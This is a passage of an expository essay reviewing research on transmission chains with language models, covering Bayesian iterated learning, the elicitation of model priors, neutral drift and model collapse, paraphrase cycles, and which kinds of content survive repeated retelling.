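In the bakery example, a maximiser that receives "temporary" always accepts it. If it receives "permanent", it compares 0.4(1 − *e*) with 0.6*e*. When the error rate *e* is below 0.4, the first number is larger, so the agent accepts whichever word it receives and its prior has no effect. Errors are equally likely in both directions, so the chain ends at 50/50. Between 0.4 and 0.5, the prior outweighs the message, so every agent chooses "temporary" whichever word it receives, and the split is 100/0 from the first step.

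The table gives the percentage of chains that hold "temporary" if all of them start from an agent that holds "permanent".

| Error rate | Samplers, 1 step | Samplers, 10 steps | Samplers, end | Maximisers, 1 step | Maximisers, 10 steps | Maximisers, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 21 | 60 | 1 | 9 | 50 |
| 10% | 22 | 59 | 60 | 10 | 45 | 50 |
| 30% | 51 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 45% | 59 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

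A 60% preference can therefore disappear or become total, depending on how reliable the messages are. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion from a Bayesian model and an experiment in which adults learned an artificial language. Weak biases can have strong effects as they accumulate, but strong biases can have little or no effect.

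With more than two hypotheses, maximisers can turn a slight preference into a dominant pattern. In their earlier paper, *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths modelled languages that assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as verbs fall into classes that form the past tense differently. Four of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, with every meaning in the same class. The prior only slightly favours regularity, giving each fully regular language a probability of 0.0058 and each fully irregular one 0.0034. Together, the four regular languages account for 2.3% of the prior.

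Each learner saw a number of examples, with a 5% chance of error in each, and chose the most probable language. In the long run, learners spoke a fully regular language 58% of the time if each saw ten examples, 70% if each saw six and 84% if each saw three. Learners who instead picked a language at random, in proportion to its probability, would have spoken a fully regular one 2.3% of the time, regardless of the number of examples.

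The difference comes from what learners do when the data fit more than one language. Suppose the examples show three meanings, all in class *a*, and nothing about the fourth. Leaving errors aside, four languages fit. The prior makes the fully regular one about 1.3 times as likely as each of the others, so a sampler chooses it 30% of the time, while a maximiser always chooses it. Fewer examples leave more such gaps where the preference can decide the outcome.

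The size of the preference therefore often doesn't matter, since a ratio of 1.3 and a ratio of 13 lead a maximiser to the same choice. In *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, Kirby (2017) reports as the main result of the 2007 work that learners must have some bias towards regularity, but its strength makes no difference to the languages that emerge. In his lecture course *Simulating Language*, he adds that this depends on learners picking the best hypothesis. Even then, a strong enough prior can change which hypothesis is best. In the bakery example with an error rate of 10%, any prior for "temporary" between 50% and 90% gives an even split, and a prior above 90% gives 100/0.

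Kirby also describes an experiment in which he and Tamariz had people copy abstract drawings in chains. Some participants kept the previous drawing in view, and others drew it from memory. Both groups made errors, but the drawings became steadily simpler only in the memory chains, where less information got through. The experimenters confirmed the simplification by measuring how far compression software could shrink the scanned images. A language model that rephrases a text is like the participants who could see the drawing. A model that writes a short summary creates a different kind of bottleneck, because it passes on less information to the next model.

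Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, repeated the language experiments with Meta's Llama 3 70B, set to choose the most likely word each time. The model learned made-up words, such as "watopo", for combinations of shape, colour and number, and its output became the next generation's vocabulary. The languages became easier for the model to learn over the generations, but some ended with degenerate vocabularies, in which too many meanings shared a word. People do not usually produce these, so the same procedure can expose different biases in different learners.

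### Three senses of amplification

Researchers who say that a chain amplifies a bias may mean any of three things:

- accumulation, in which the shift away from the starting text grows with each step;
- replacement, in which the end state reflects the agents and not the input, yet is no more extreme than what one agent would produce unprompted, with no message to go on;
- exaggeration, in which the end state is more extreme than an agent's unprompted output.

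Griffiths and Kalish's theorem supports accumulation and replacement. With an error rate of 1%, a chain of samplers that starts at "permanent" has a 2% chance of giving "temporary" after one step and a 21% chance after ten. The chance eventually reaches 60%, whatever the starting answer was. A sampler that receives no message also answers "temporary" 60% of the time, so the chain erases the evidence without making the preference for "temporary" stronger than each sampler's own.

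With maximisers, regular languages hold 2.3% of the prior but make up 84% of the languages in the chain. The chain is therefore more regular than the learner's beliefs, but less regular than its unprompted output, since a maximiser with no examples to go on would choose a fully regular language every time. An experimenter could easily confuse beliefs with choices when testing a language model, for example by measuring its leanings at a temperature of 1 and then running the chain at 0. The chain might well look more extreme, but so might a single answer at a temperature of 0, so a fair comparison needs the same settings for both measurements.

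The theorem assumes that samplers correctly judge how reliable the messages are. If they misjudge this, they can produce real exaggeration. If every message in the bakery chain is correct but the agents think 10% are wrong, an agent that receives "permanent" changes it to "temporary" 14% of the time, and one that receives "temporary" changes it to "permanent" 7% of the time. The chain ends with "temporary" at 67%, although an unprompted agent says it only 60% of the time. The smaller the suspected error rate, the closer the end state comes to 69%, though the chain takes longer to get there. An agent makes this mistake whenever it "corrects" a faithful report because the report seems unlikely. The exaggeration is modest, because the odds in favour of "temporary" rise from 1.5 to at most 2.25, the square of 1.5.

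Strong attraction in the telephone-game experiment is evidence of replacement. To show exaggeration, an experimenter would also have to ask the same model for texts with no input and find that the chains ended with more extreme texts than those. The difference matters for organizations of agents because replacement is enough to lose the evidence the agents pass along, but only exaggeration would give a group a more extreme view than its members hold.

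### Eliciting the priors of GPT-4

If chains end at the prior, an experimenter can run a chain to find out what the prior is. Psychologists had done this with people for years before Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, put it into a fresh prompt and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 iterations for each task, at a temperature of 1 to imitate sampling, and the model's weights stayed fixed throughout. The program generated each new age from the model's prediction, whereas in a transmission chain the model writes the next message itself.

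The tasks covered three areas in which psychologists had already run such chains with people. The first was causal strength, or how strongly a protein turns a gene on or off, given the results of an imaginary experiment. The second was the bias of a coin. The third was everyday quantities: men's lifespans, film takings, poem lengths, pharaohs' reigns, film running times and cake baking times.

GPT-4's final answers resembled the human ones in most cases. For the everyday quantities, the most common values matched. The two distributions differed most for the reigns of pharaohs. People overestimate these because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's answers were closer to the truth. Zhu and Griffiths had to compare the answers by eye because the human data existed only as published graphs.

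They also tested whether the elicited prior could predict new answers by asking GPT-4 for more causal judgments, with varying numbers of DNA samples, and comparing three Bayesian models that differed only in their prior. For proteins that turn a gene on, the model's predictions correlated with GPT-4's judgments at 0.86 with the elicited prior, 0.85 with a uniform prior that treats all causal strengths as equally likely, and 0.79 with a prior that favours simple, strong causes. For proteins that turn a gene off, the correlations were 0.79, 0.72 and 0.68, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error. The elicited prior was therefore somewhat better overall, though its advantage over the uniform prior was small for proteins that turn a gene on.

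The causal chains started from four different pairs of strengths and settled into a stable distribution by the seventh or eighth iteration, which is evidence of replacement. The evidence of convergence is weaker elsewhere. Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the chains for film takings needed 11 of the 12 iterations to converge, which left only one to confirm that they had settled. They estimated that the coin chains needed only one iteration, but the answers kept spreading towards 0% and 100% heads after that. The Mann–Whitney test, which they used for the causal chains, mainly detects a shift in one direction, so it could easily miss answers that spread evenly in both directions.

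Zhu and Griffiths then used the method on questions that models of the time often declined to answer directly. GPT-4's median final answer was 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. No human priors were available for comparison, so the validity of these figures depends entirely on the method.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied the same theory more widely, to models that generate training examples for their successors and to groups of agents that respond to one another. They derived predictions from Bayesian iterated learning and reported that experiments on several language models supported them. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), they proved that Griffiths and Kalish's result carries over if in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples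 in its prompt, approximates Bayesian inference. Repeated self-training would then strengthen a prior bias at every round. On that description, the proof supports accumulation and replacement, but a chain that converges on a prior does not go beyond it.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* extends the work to retraining, where the weights do change. It is more cautious about the theory, calling the match between a model's biases and a Bayesian prior a "structural correspondence" rather than a mathematical equivalence.

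### Whether language models have priors

All of this assumes that language models behave approximately like Bayesian learners. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their method depends on GPT-4 giving each answer in proportion to its posterior probability, and that the relationship between predicting words and Bayesian inference needs more study. Sampling words at a temperature of 1 does not guarantee that proportion. A model may put nearly all its probability on one answer and so give it almost every time.

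In the coin task, GPT-4's chains ended near 0% or 100% heads. If chains reveal a model's prior, this would mean that GPT-4 expects most coins to land the same way every time. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the model has almost no prior and just scales up what it sees, so that 3 heads in 10 flips lead it to predict 30 in 100. The program then flips an imaginary coin with a 30% chance of heads ten times. The average result is still 3 heads, but any one chain may get 2 or 5, and the model will treat that result as the new rate. Eventually every chain reaches 0 or 10 heads and stays there.

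Such a chain ends at all heads or all tails even without a prior that favors extreme coins. Because the average never changes, the proportion of chains that end at all heads equals the proportion of heads at the start. For example, 30% of chains that start with 3 heads in 10 end at all heads. Cui and Yu call the resulting distribution a "false prior" and propose testing for it by starting chains from different values and checking whether they end in the same distribution.

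Cui and Yu ran the test on six models from 2024 at a temperature of 1. In the coin task, GPT-4o mini's chains ended where the scaling-up explanation predicts, and the share of chains at all heads rose in line with the starting number of heads. For three other models, the chains ended in the same distribution from every start, and none favoured the extremes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and Claude 3 Haiku's chains gathered around 50% heads, while Llama 3.1 70B's leaned towards few heads. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4 itself, so they have shown only that its U-shaped answers may be a false prior.

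GPT-4o's chains almost always ended at 100% heads. Cui and Yu traced this to the model's tendency to avoid predicting 0 heads. If it answers 1 in 100 after a set of flips with no heads, for instance, the next ten flips will include a head about one time in ten, and the chain can move up again. A chain at 10 heads has no comparable way to move back down. A habit that affects only one kind of input therefore determines where nearly every chain ends. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, instead avoided predicting all heads. GPT-4o's result would be a striking case of exaggeration if the model predicted about 50 heads in 100 for a coin with no record of flips, but Cui and Yu do not report its answer.

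Zhu and Griffiths got better results on the lifespan task, where all six models reached similar distributions from different starting ages. A model that relied only on the likelihood would predict that a man of 40 will die at 40, because that lifespan makes meeting him at 40 most probable. None of the six models did this, so they were evidently using background knowledge about how long people live.

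A model can pass the test without sampling from a posterior. In the bakery example, a chain of maximisers with a 60/40 prior would pass, because it ends at 50/50 from either start if the error rate is below 40%. Cui and Yu accept that some deterministic rules could converge in this way. An end state that doesn't depend on the start must come from the agents and the procedure, but it may differ from the agents' prior.

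Griffiths and Kalish partly answered the general objection in advance. They wrote that a prior is better understood as a measure of how much evidence the learner would need before adopting a hypothesis, and that it need not be a belief the learner holds. It includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to reach. For a language model, that would cover its training data, its fine-tuning and the instruction in the prompt. On this reading, a model has a different prior for each instruction, so a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

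A frozen model with a fixed prompt and a temperature above zero turns each text into the next with fixed probabilities, so the sequence of texts is a Markov chain. If the texts have a maximum length and any text can eventually lead to any other, then by a standard theorem the long-run distribution depends only on the model, the prompt and the settings, not on the starting text. The theorem doesn't involve priors, and Bayes' rule is needed only to work out what the long-run distribution will be.

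However, if a model hardly ever turns a gloomy text into a cheerful one, chains can stay in two separate groups for far more steps than anyone will run, as the two peaks in Llama's positivity scores suggest. At a temperature of 0, or if the software rules out unlikely words, some texts may never lead to others, so where a chain ends can depend on where it began, no matter how long it runs.

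## Random loss, repeating cycles and directed pull

The explanations so far all start from a bias in the agents, such as a prior or a habit of avoiding one kind of answer. Repeated copying can also make texts more alike when nothing favours one version over another.

Suppose a program writes 1,000 words by drawing each one at random from an existing text. If a word makes up one in a thousand of that text, each draw has a 99.9% chance of missing it, and all 1,000 draws miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a word ten times as common, the probability is only about 1 in 23,000. In general, a word with frequency *p* is missing from a batch of *M* words with probability (1 − *p*)ᴹ. Rare words are therefore more likely to disappear, even though the program treats every word alike. If a second program then draws only from the new batch, the missing words cannot come back.

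### Loss without preference

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that this process is the Wright–Fisher model, which biologists use to describe neutral drift, in which gene variants that give no advantage spread or die out by chance. Suppose a word fills *k* of the *M* places in a text. In the next batch it fills *k* places on average, but the number fluctuates from batch to batch until it reaches 0 or *M*, where it stays. Because the average is still *k* at that point, the word must take over the whole text with probability *k*/*M* and vanish with probability 1 − *k*/*M*. A word that fills one place in 1,000 therefore has a 99.9% chance of vanishing. Replacing only part of the text in each round slows the process but leaves these odds unchanged.

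Every run eventually settles on a single word, but the word differs between runs. A word that starts with 60% of the places takes over in 60% of the runs. An attractor would bring the runs to the same word whatever the initial shares were. The scaling-up rule that Cui and Yu proposed for the coin task is neutral in this sense, so the share of chains ending at all heads matched the initial share of heads.

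Transmission chains can also lose details at random. Suppose each rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping each remaining detail, whatever it is about. After 50 steps, about 8% of the details remain on average. A report that began with 100 details would keep about eight, and one with 20 would keep one or two. The fitted line described earlier would give an attractor of strength 0.92 at zero details. The chains do move toward zero, but this result doesn't show which content the model favours.

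### Fixed points, cycles and wandering

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* treats a chain as a Markov process, in which each text depends only on the one before it, and divides the sentences the chain can visit into transient and recurrent ones. A chain eventually leaves transient sentences for good, but it keeps returning to a recurrent sentence once it has reached one. The recurrent part may be a single fixed point or a cycle of sentences that repeat in a fixed order.

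One chain in that study began with the sentence "We begin with a prologue." At a temperature of 0, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B repeatedly changed "begin" to "start" and back again. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same opening, never returned to it and ended up alternating between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue".

Neither cycle would draw in a sentence about the weather, so neither is an attractor in the sense used here.

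The experimenters took the first sentences of 450 documents, 150 each from a book-summary dataset, film scripts and BBC news. They ran 50 rounds of rephrasing on Qwen, Llama, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. Chains at a temperature of 0 usually settled within a few steps, while those at 0.7 kept changing for longer and produced many more distinct sentences. Longer opening sentences generally led to more variety, though the correlation was weak for the film scripts.

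To see whether the wandering would stop, the experimenters extended the GPT-4o mini chains to 500 steps at the same temperature. The chains produced an average of 24 to 31 distinct sentences in the first 50 steps, depending on the dataset, and 104 to 163 over all 500. New sentences therefore became rarer after the first 50 steps, averaging roughly nine to 15 per 50 steps. Between 66% and 76% of chains still produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 steps, while only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer.

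These counts treat two sentences as different even if only a comma has changed, so some of the apparent exploration may be trivial. Whole paragraphs seldom repeated exactly within 50 rounds, but individual sentences often did. Whether a chain appears to be cycling or exploring can therefore depend on whether repeats are counted by sentence or by paragraph.

The experimenters also used the first half of the 500 steps to estimate the probabilities of moving between each chain's most frequent sentences. The long-run distribution implied by these probabilities predicted the second half less accurately than the plain frequencies from the first half did. After 500 steps, the chains had not settled into a long-run distribution.

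*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of this delay. At each step, a program blanked out one randomly chosen word, and a fill-in-the-blank model such as Google's BERT filled it in. Any text can eventually turn into any other this way, so there is only one long-run distribution. Even so, chains stayed among similar texts for hundreds or thousands of steps before moving on.

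They examined one such trap closely, a set of 100-word texts made up almost entirely of exclamation marks. In all 200 texts they sampled from its edge, the next step was more likely to add an exclamation mark than to remove one. The time needed to escape therefore grows exponentially with the length of the text. The pull is real but local, so a chain that starts elsewhere may never come near the trap. An experimenter who ran a few chains for 50 steps could easily mistake such a trap for the place where all chains end.

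### How the instruction shapes the path

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on what causes cycles. They ran 15 rounds of paraphrase on 1,000 English sentences, as well as on paragraphs and Chinese sentences. They compared each paraphrase with the one two steps earlier, using a score of 1 for identical wording. GPT-4o scored 0.81, Qwen2.5 7B 0.86 and Llama 3 70B 0.60. When they compared every pair of steps, the even-numbered paraphrases resembled one another and so did the odd-numbered ones, while neighbours differed more. This pattern establishes a cycle, which the scores alone do not, because a text that had stopped changing would also score 1.

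Wang and colleagues attribute this to paraphrase working in both directions. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is usually a good paraphrase of B. A model told to reword B cannot return B, and A is a fluent alternative that fits the instruction, even though the model has no record of it. They tested the idea by also showing the model the previous paraphrase and requiring the new one to differ from both texts. The cycle then took three steps, which is good evidence that its length depends on what the instruction forbids.

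Two-step patterns also appeared when models polished a text, clarified it, made it more formal or translated it back and forth. The cycles persisted under random switching between four instructions and alternation between four models. Higher temperatures made successive paraphrases differ more, but the two-step pattern remained until the text turned into nonsense. Editing 5% of each text between rounds had a limited effect. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping the positions of words lowered it to 0.62.

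These results seem to conflict with those of *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, where chains wandered for a long time under sampling. There, alternating between two instructions, or between GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, increased the number of distinct sentences, though some still recurred. Much of the difference probably comes from the methods. Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates in each round and passed on the most probable one, which removes much of the randomness. When they chose a candidate at random instead, the cycle weakened. They also counted near-repetitions, whereas the other study counted only exact ones, and a chain can keep producing new sentences while alternating between two groups of loosely similar wordings.

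In round-trip translation, Google Translate, which gives nearly the same output every time for the same input, produced fewer distinct sentences than GPT-4o mini with sampling. Some sentences soon reached a fixed point, and others moved among a few close variants.

An instruction can also keep a chain from settling. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* reports two chains that started from the same sentence about music. In the first, the small model DeepSeek-R1 8B repeatedly rewrote the text, and the chain settled. Similarity between successive versions was 0.82 to 0.95, where 1 means the same meaning. In the second, the instruction was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea. Similarity between successive versions was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and no stable cluster formed in 50 steps.

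The model was the same, so if the two runs were typical, the instruction must account for most of this difference. The experiment used only one opening sentence, so it cannot show whether the result holds more widely. The lack of a cluster also does not rule out an attractor in a single property. A chain might move from music to war to mathematics and remain equally solemn throughout, and a measure of overall meaning could miss that.

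### When models learn from the output

Neutral drift does more damage when developers retrain models on model-written text, because a form missing from the training data may also disappear from the next model. Riis illustrated this with trigram models, which choose each word by counting what followed the previous two words in their training text. A model learned from the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle and wrote a replacement of the same length, and the next model learned only from that replacement. After 12 rounds, 47% of the distinct words survived but only 21% of the distinct three-word sequences. A sequence survives only if all its words survive and appear again in the right order, so it is lost more easily than a single word. Texts by Jane Austen and Charles Darwin lost slightly more. When each round replaced only a quarter of the text, more than 80% of the words survived for all three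 authors.

Real systems rarely republish everything they generate. Riis therefore compares two rules for what enters the shared text. Under a descriptive rule, agents publish whatever fits the existing statistics. Under a normative rule, they publish what meets a standard, such as a proof being valid or a program passing its tests.

One of Riis's examples shows why the rule matters. The original text is the repeating sequence 001001001…, and a model chooses each symbol based only on the one before. After a 1 it always writes 0, but after a 0 it writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. A third of the three-symbol stretches in its output will be 000 or 101, neither of which occurs in the original. Later models that learn from this output cannot tell from it that every third symbol was a 1, so republishing cannot restore the pattern. An editor can preserve the pattern by accepting only text with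 exactly two 0s between 1s in every round.

Riis proves a general version of this. Under descriptive publication, the text ends in a state where short stretches predict everything that can be predicted, and even agents that plan several words ahead gain nothing from doing so. Under a normative rule that requires longer patterns than the models can produce by themselves, some of those patterns persist. The proof covers rules that gradually favour better text, but not every hard cut-off. Both processes can settle into a stable state, so one cannot tell from stability alone whether a text has lost its structure. A filter that rewards whatever is already typical has the same effect as republication.

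*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* tested filtering on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the experimenters trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They ran every condition five times. Without a filter, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its initial diversity in the Llama chains, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Neutral drift alone could make rare constructions lose more diversity than common ones.

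Random loss alone does not easily explain what happened to verbs. The share of regular forms in a set of English verbs rose from 62% to 87%, and regularity also rose in German and Turkish. Under neutral drift, a form's average share over many runs stays the same, so a consistent rise indicates a bias toward regular forms. Random loss may still have contributed. If chance makes "wrung" too rare for a model to learn, the model can use the regular rule to produce "wringed" instead.

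The experimenters also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a line fitted between the first and last scores would have missed the rise. Discarding a random 30% of the passages made no detectable difference, with a final score of 0.33. Discarding the worst 30%, as judged by a larger model on tasks such as answering questions about the passage, kept the score at 0.48. The benefit came from the choice of passages rather than their smaller number, as Riis's theory would predict. Irregular verb forms still declined by 15% with this filter, compared with 43% without it.

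Only part of this applies to a frozen model, which can reuse a word that has dropped out of the text. A chain may even produce more variety as it moves away from a single opening sentence. But a lost fact, such as the day of the bakery fire, can return only by a lucky guess. The filtering results do not show what would happen in a relay, because the filters chose training data and did not compare each passage with an original. A filter for well-written text could keep a passage that is fluent but wrong.

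### Telling pull from noise

Neutral drift, separate cycles and an attractor can each make a single chain look stable, but they should produce different results across many chains.

| Process | Repeated runs from one text | Runs from different texts | Average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral drift between rival forms | End with different forms | End in proportions that reflect the starting shares | Stays at the starting value |
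| Separate cycles or traps | Often end among the same few texts | End in different places | Depends on the starting texts |
| Pull towards one attractor | End close to one value | End close to the same value | Moves towards that value |

A wide range of starting texts is therefore essential, preferably with some on either side of the suspected attractor. It can also reveal multiple attractors. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hintze and colleagues in which software repeatedly turned text into an image and described the image in new text. The 700 chains ended at 12 common visual themes.

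Runs that start from the same text can end differently by chance alone. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, pairs of undisturbed GPT-4o mini runs from the same prompt ended in different groups of texts about 35% of the time after 30 steps. Inserting new text into one run raised this to about 67% at most, so the insertion accounted for only about 32 percentage points. These loops kept their earlier text, unlike transmission chains, so the figures may not apply to chains.

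The remaining requirement is a neutral baseline, a process that changes the text without the model's preferences. Such a baseline is easier to build for computer programs than for prose, because software can generate random valid changes to a program. Gurkan and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to modify short programs that steer an agent around a grid, and accepted every valid result for 300 steps. They used 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. For the baseline, they ran chains in which software replaced a random part of the program with randomly generated code.

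Each baseline chain visited about 143 different program structures. The median chain with the language model visited about ten, and spent most of its steps swapping small elements, such as "left" for "right", within a structure it had already used. Valid programs were plentiful, so the narrowing came from the model and its instruction.

The number of structures a chain visited depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. In 30 runs of each of four wordings, chains asked for "exploratory modifications" visited an average of 140 structures, close to the baseline, while those asked for "a small mutation" visited an average of 1.7. The number also varied between models. One chain of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with reasoning switched on, visited 225 structures, while one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 never left its first. The comparison between models is less reliable because each combination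 of model and wording was run only once.

The baseline is imperfect because a model that follows a request for a small change will visit fewer structures than software that may replace half the program. A fairer comparison would limit the random changes to the size of the model's changes. The number of structures also doesn't show whether chains from the three starting programs ended in the same place, so the experiment is strong evidence of narrow exploration but weaker evidence of a shared attractor.

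The same kind of baseline would strengthen the best evidence for attraction in prose. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's sweetener chains, the averages for cautious and assertive texts moved towards each other. Neutral drift between cautious and assertive wording would have left those averages unchanged. Random omission might have brought them together, because losing "perhaps" makes a cautious text sound more confident and losing "undeniably" makes an assertive one sound less so. Deleting phrases at random, at the same rate as the model dropped them, would show how much of the convergence omission alone can produce.

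## What happens to stories and claims as they are passed on

Gossip, warnings and dates would all disappear at about the same rate if a chain lost details at random. Experimenters can test this by sorting a story's details into kinds and counting how many of each kind remain after each step. The style scores that Perez and colleagues used can't test this because they don't track facts.

### Five experiments with ChatGPT

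In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested whether a language model keeps the kinds of content that people keep. They gave the material from five earlier chain experiments with people to the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered on 9 January 2023. In four of the experiments, the prompt asked for a shorter summary and allowed the model to "omit some information". The model then summarised that summary, and summarised the result again. Each story went through five of these three-step chains. They registered their predictions in advance. An independent coder who did not know the predictions checked their counts of surviving details in these four experiments, and the two sets of counts largely agreed.

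The first story describes a couple, Sarah and James, preparing dinner for James's boss. Some details fit gender stereotypes, such as Sarah having her hair done and James watching sport on television. Others go against them, such as James vacuuming and Sarah coming home late after drinking with friends. Averaged over the three steps, ChatGPT kept the stereotypical details about six percentage points more often than the others. People showed the same preference over a whole chain, but the early participants in the human experiment favoured the details that broke the stereotype, whereas ChatGPT kept more of the stereotypical ones starting with its first summary.

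The second story follows a young woman on a flight abroad. Eight events are good, such as a move to business class, and eight are bad, such as sitting next to someone with a nasty cold. ChatGPT kept bad events more often than good ones by 12 percentage points, or about one event in eight. Another eight details were ambiguous, such as a young man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. ChatGPT mostly resolved these details negatively, as people had done. This is stronger evidence of a directed change than the missing events are, because leaving out events can't make an ambiguous detail negative.

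The third experiment compared social with nonsocial information. In its story, a student called Nancy lives in a state with dry summers and forest fires, asks the way to a swimming pool, oversleeps and misses a lecture, and has an affair with a married professor. The social passages, about the directions and the affair, scored 32 points higher than the other two. Most of that lead came from the affair. In the human experiment, people had remembered gossip and ordinary social information equally well, but each passage was passed along a separate chain. Acerbi and Stubbersfield combined the passages into one story that ended with the affair, so ChatGPT may have kept the affair because it was the climax of the plot, not because it was gossip.

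In the fourth experiment, the model chose statements instead of retelling a story. It read a report on a product, such as a brand of running shoes, and then eight statements about it. Two described dangers, two described lesser drawbacks and four were neutral. The model picked seven to tell a friend who was thinking of buying the product, then six of those seven, and so on until three remained. Warnings of danger, such as sprained ankles, had a lead of 52 points, while drawbacks such as a bad smell beat neutral statements by only seven. People had made similar choices. But the prompt asked which items the friend most needed for a good decision, and a warning about injuries is a sensible answer, so the result can be explained without any special attraction to threats.

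The last experiment used two invented creation myths with many kinds of content. The prediction, again based on human results, was that three kinds would survive best: social information, negative emotion and biologically counterintuitive events, such as hairs from a man's chin turning into spiders. Together, these three led the rest by about eight points.

All five results went in the same direction as the human ones, which is hard to reconcile with purely random loss. They are weaker evidence that the preferences are general, because running one story five times shows only that the model treats that story consistently. Another story about a couple and a dinner party might give a different result. Acerbi and Stubbersfield also compared only the direction of the effects, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT's preferences were stronger or weaker than people's.

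Repetition contributed little, since the preferences were already visible after the first step. The experimenters stopped at three steps because most of the change in pilot runs had happened in the first. The experiments are therefore evidence that the model had these preferences, but little evidence that a chain amplifies them. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attributed the preferences to the training text, which people wrote and passed on under the influence of their own biases. They warned that later models might behave differently, but expected most of the preferences to persist because developers have little reason to train away a preference for gossip or danger.

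### Facts, sources and certainty over a hundred steps

The sweetener texts described earlier came from one of five studies that Ghafouri and Ferrara ran on Gemini 3.0 Flash, a much newer model. Another study began with a 195-word news article about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million on its libraries. The article contained 26 marked details, including names, sums, quotations and hedges. As before, the model had to share the "important parts" at each of 100 steps. On average, about nine details remained at the end, in a text of about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and the texts changed little after that.

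Some details survived much more often than others. Every chain kept the name of the city and half still mentioned the City Council, and the sum of money and the quantities also lasted well. Bartlett had found that names and numbers seldom survived in human chains. Dates survived 35% of the time and the council's 6–3 vote 30%. Percentages, quotations, hedges and individual claims ended below 25%, and half of them were lost within three steps.

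About 200 people then read either the original article or a version that had gone through the whole chain and one last rewrite for a human audience. Readers of the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the transmitted version. Most readers of the transmitted version still knew the cost of the project and how many residents supported it, but only 1% could name the councilman who had voted against it. The two groups supported the project about equally.

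Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the loss of hedges leads to "certainty inflation", where tentative claims become firm ones. Their figures for the article don't establish this. The councilman's prediction that the budget was "likely to increase" would sound more certain if the chain dropped only "likely", but not if it dropped the whole prediction. Half of the claims and half of the hedges were gone after one step, so many hedges may have disappeared along with the claims they qualified.

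In the sweetener chains, where certainty was measured directly, the three most assertive texts lost 2.27 points on average and the two most cautious gained 1.70. Ghafouri and Ferrara take the difference as a sign that the model penalises overconfidence more than excessive caution. A simpler explanation is that the assertive texts started further from the level where the chains converged. The highest-scoring text started 2.8 points above that level and the lowest-scoring one 2.0 below it, so an equal pull in both directions would also have moved the assertive texts further.

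Human readers found texts more credible after transmission had moved them toward a middle level of confidence. On a seven-point scale, the credibility rating rose from 3.8 to 4.4 for a cautious text and from 3.4 to 4.3 for an assertive one. If a writer had hedged because the evidence was weak, the transmitted text would therefore make a firmer claim and seem more credible to readers. However, readers were no more willing to use sweeteners after reading the transmitted texts.

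### Disagreement, political arguments and emotion

Attribution also matters where people disagree, because readers need to know that a statement is somebody's opinion. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a neutral text on data privacy in which they set out three viewpoints, with phrases such as "some observers suggest", and stated that every approach has costs. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three viewpoints remained, and 59% of the texts still acknowledged a trade-off. They counted viewpoints by keyword, so they could have missed any that the model had reworded.

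Many of the texts had turned from a report of what people think into a framework for analysing the issue, often with a numbered list. A language model acting as judge scored the texts from 1 (viewpoints that people hold) to 5 (pure analytical structure). The average rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but the chains had split into two groups near the ends of the scale, much as the positivity scores of the Llama models did. The standard deviation was 1.88, close to the maximum of 1.98 possible with that average. If the judge gave whole-number scores, more than four-fifths of the texts must have scored either 1 or 5.

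Most chains stayed balanced, but a minority ended up telling readers what to do. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains changed how the issue was presented without pushing readers towards a position, because the average advocacy score was only 1.9 out of 5. But the standard deviation was 1.46, so at least one text in eight must have scored 4 or 5.

A further study tested political slant more directly. One text gave four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, and another gave four about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. Each text had two arguments for and two against, and each side had one argument that people tend to find persuasive and one that they don't. The researchers measured how many of each argument's eight key terms were still in the text after 100 steps. Arguments for kept 19% of their terms and arguments against kept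 20%. The persuasive arguments kept 25% and the weaker ones 14%.

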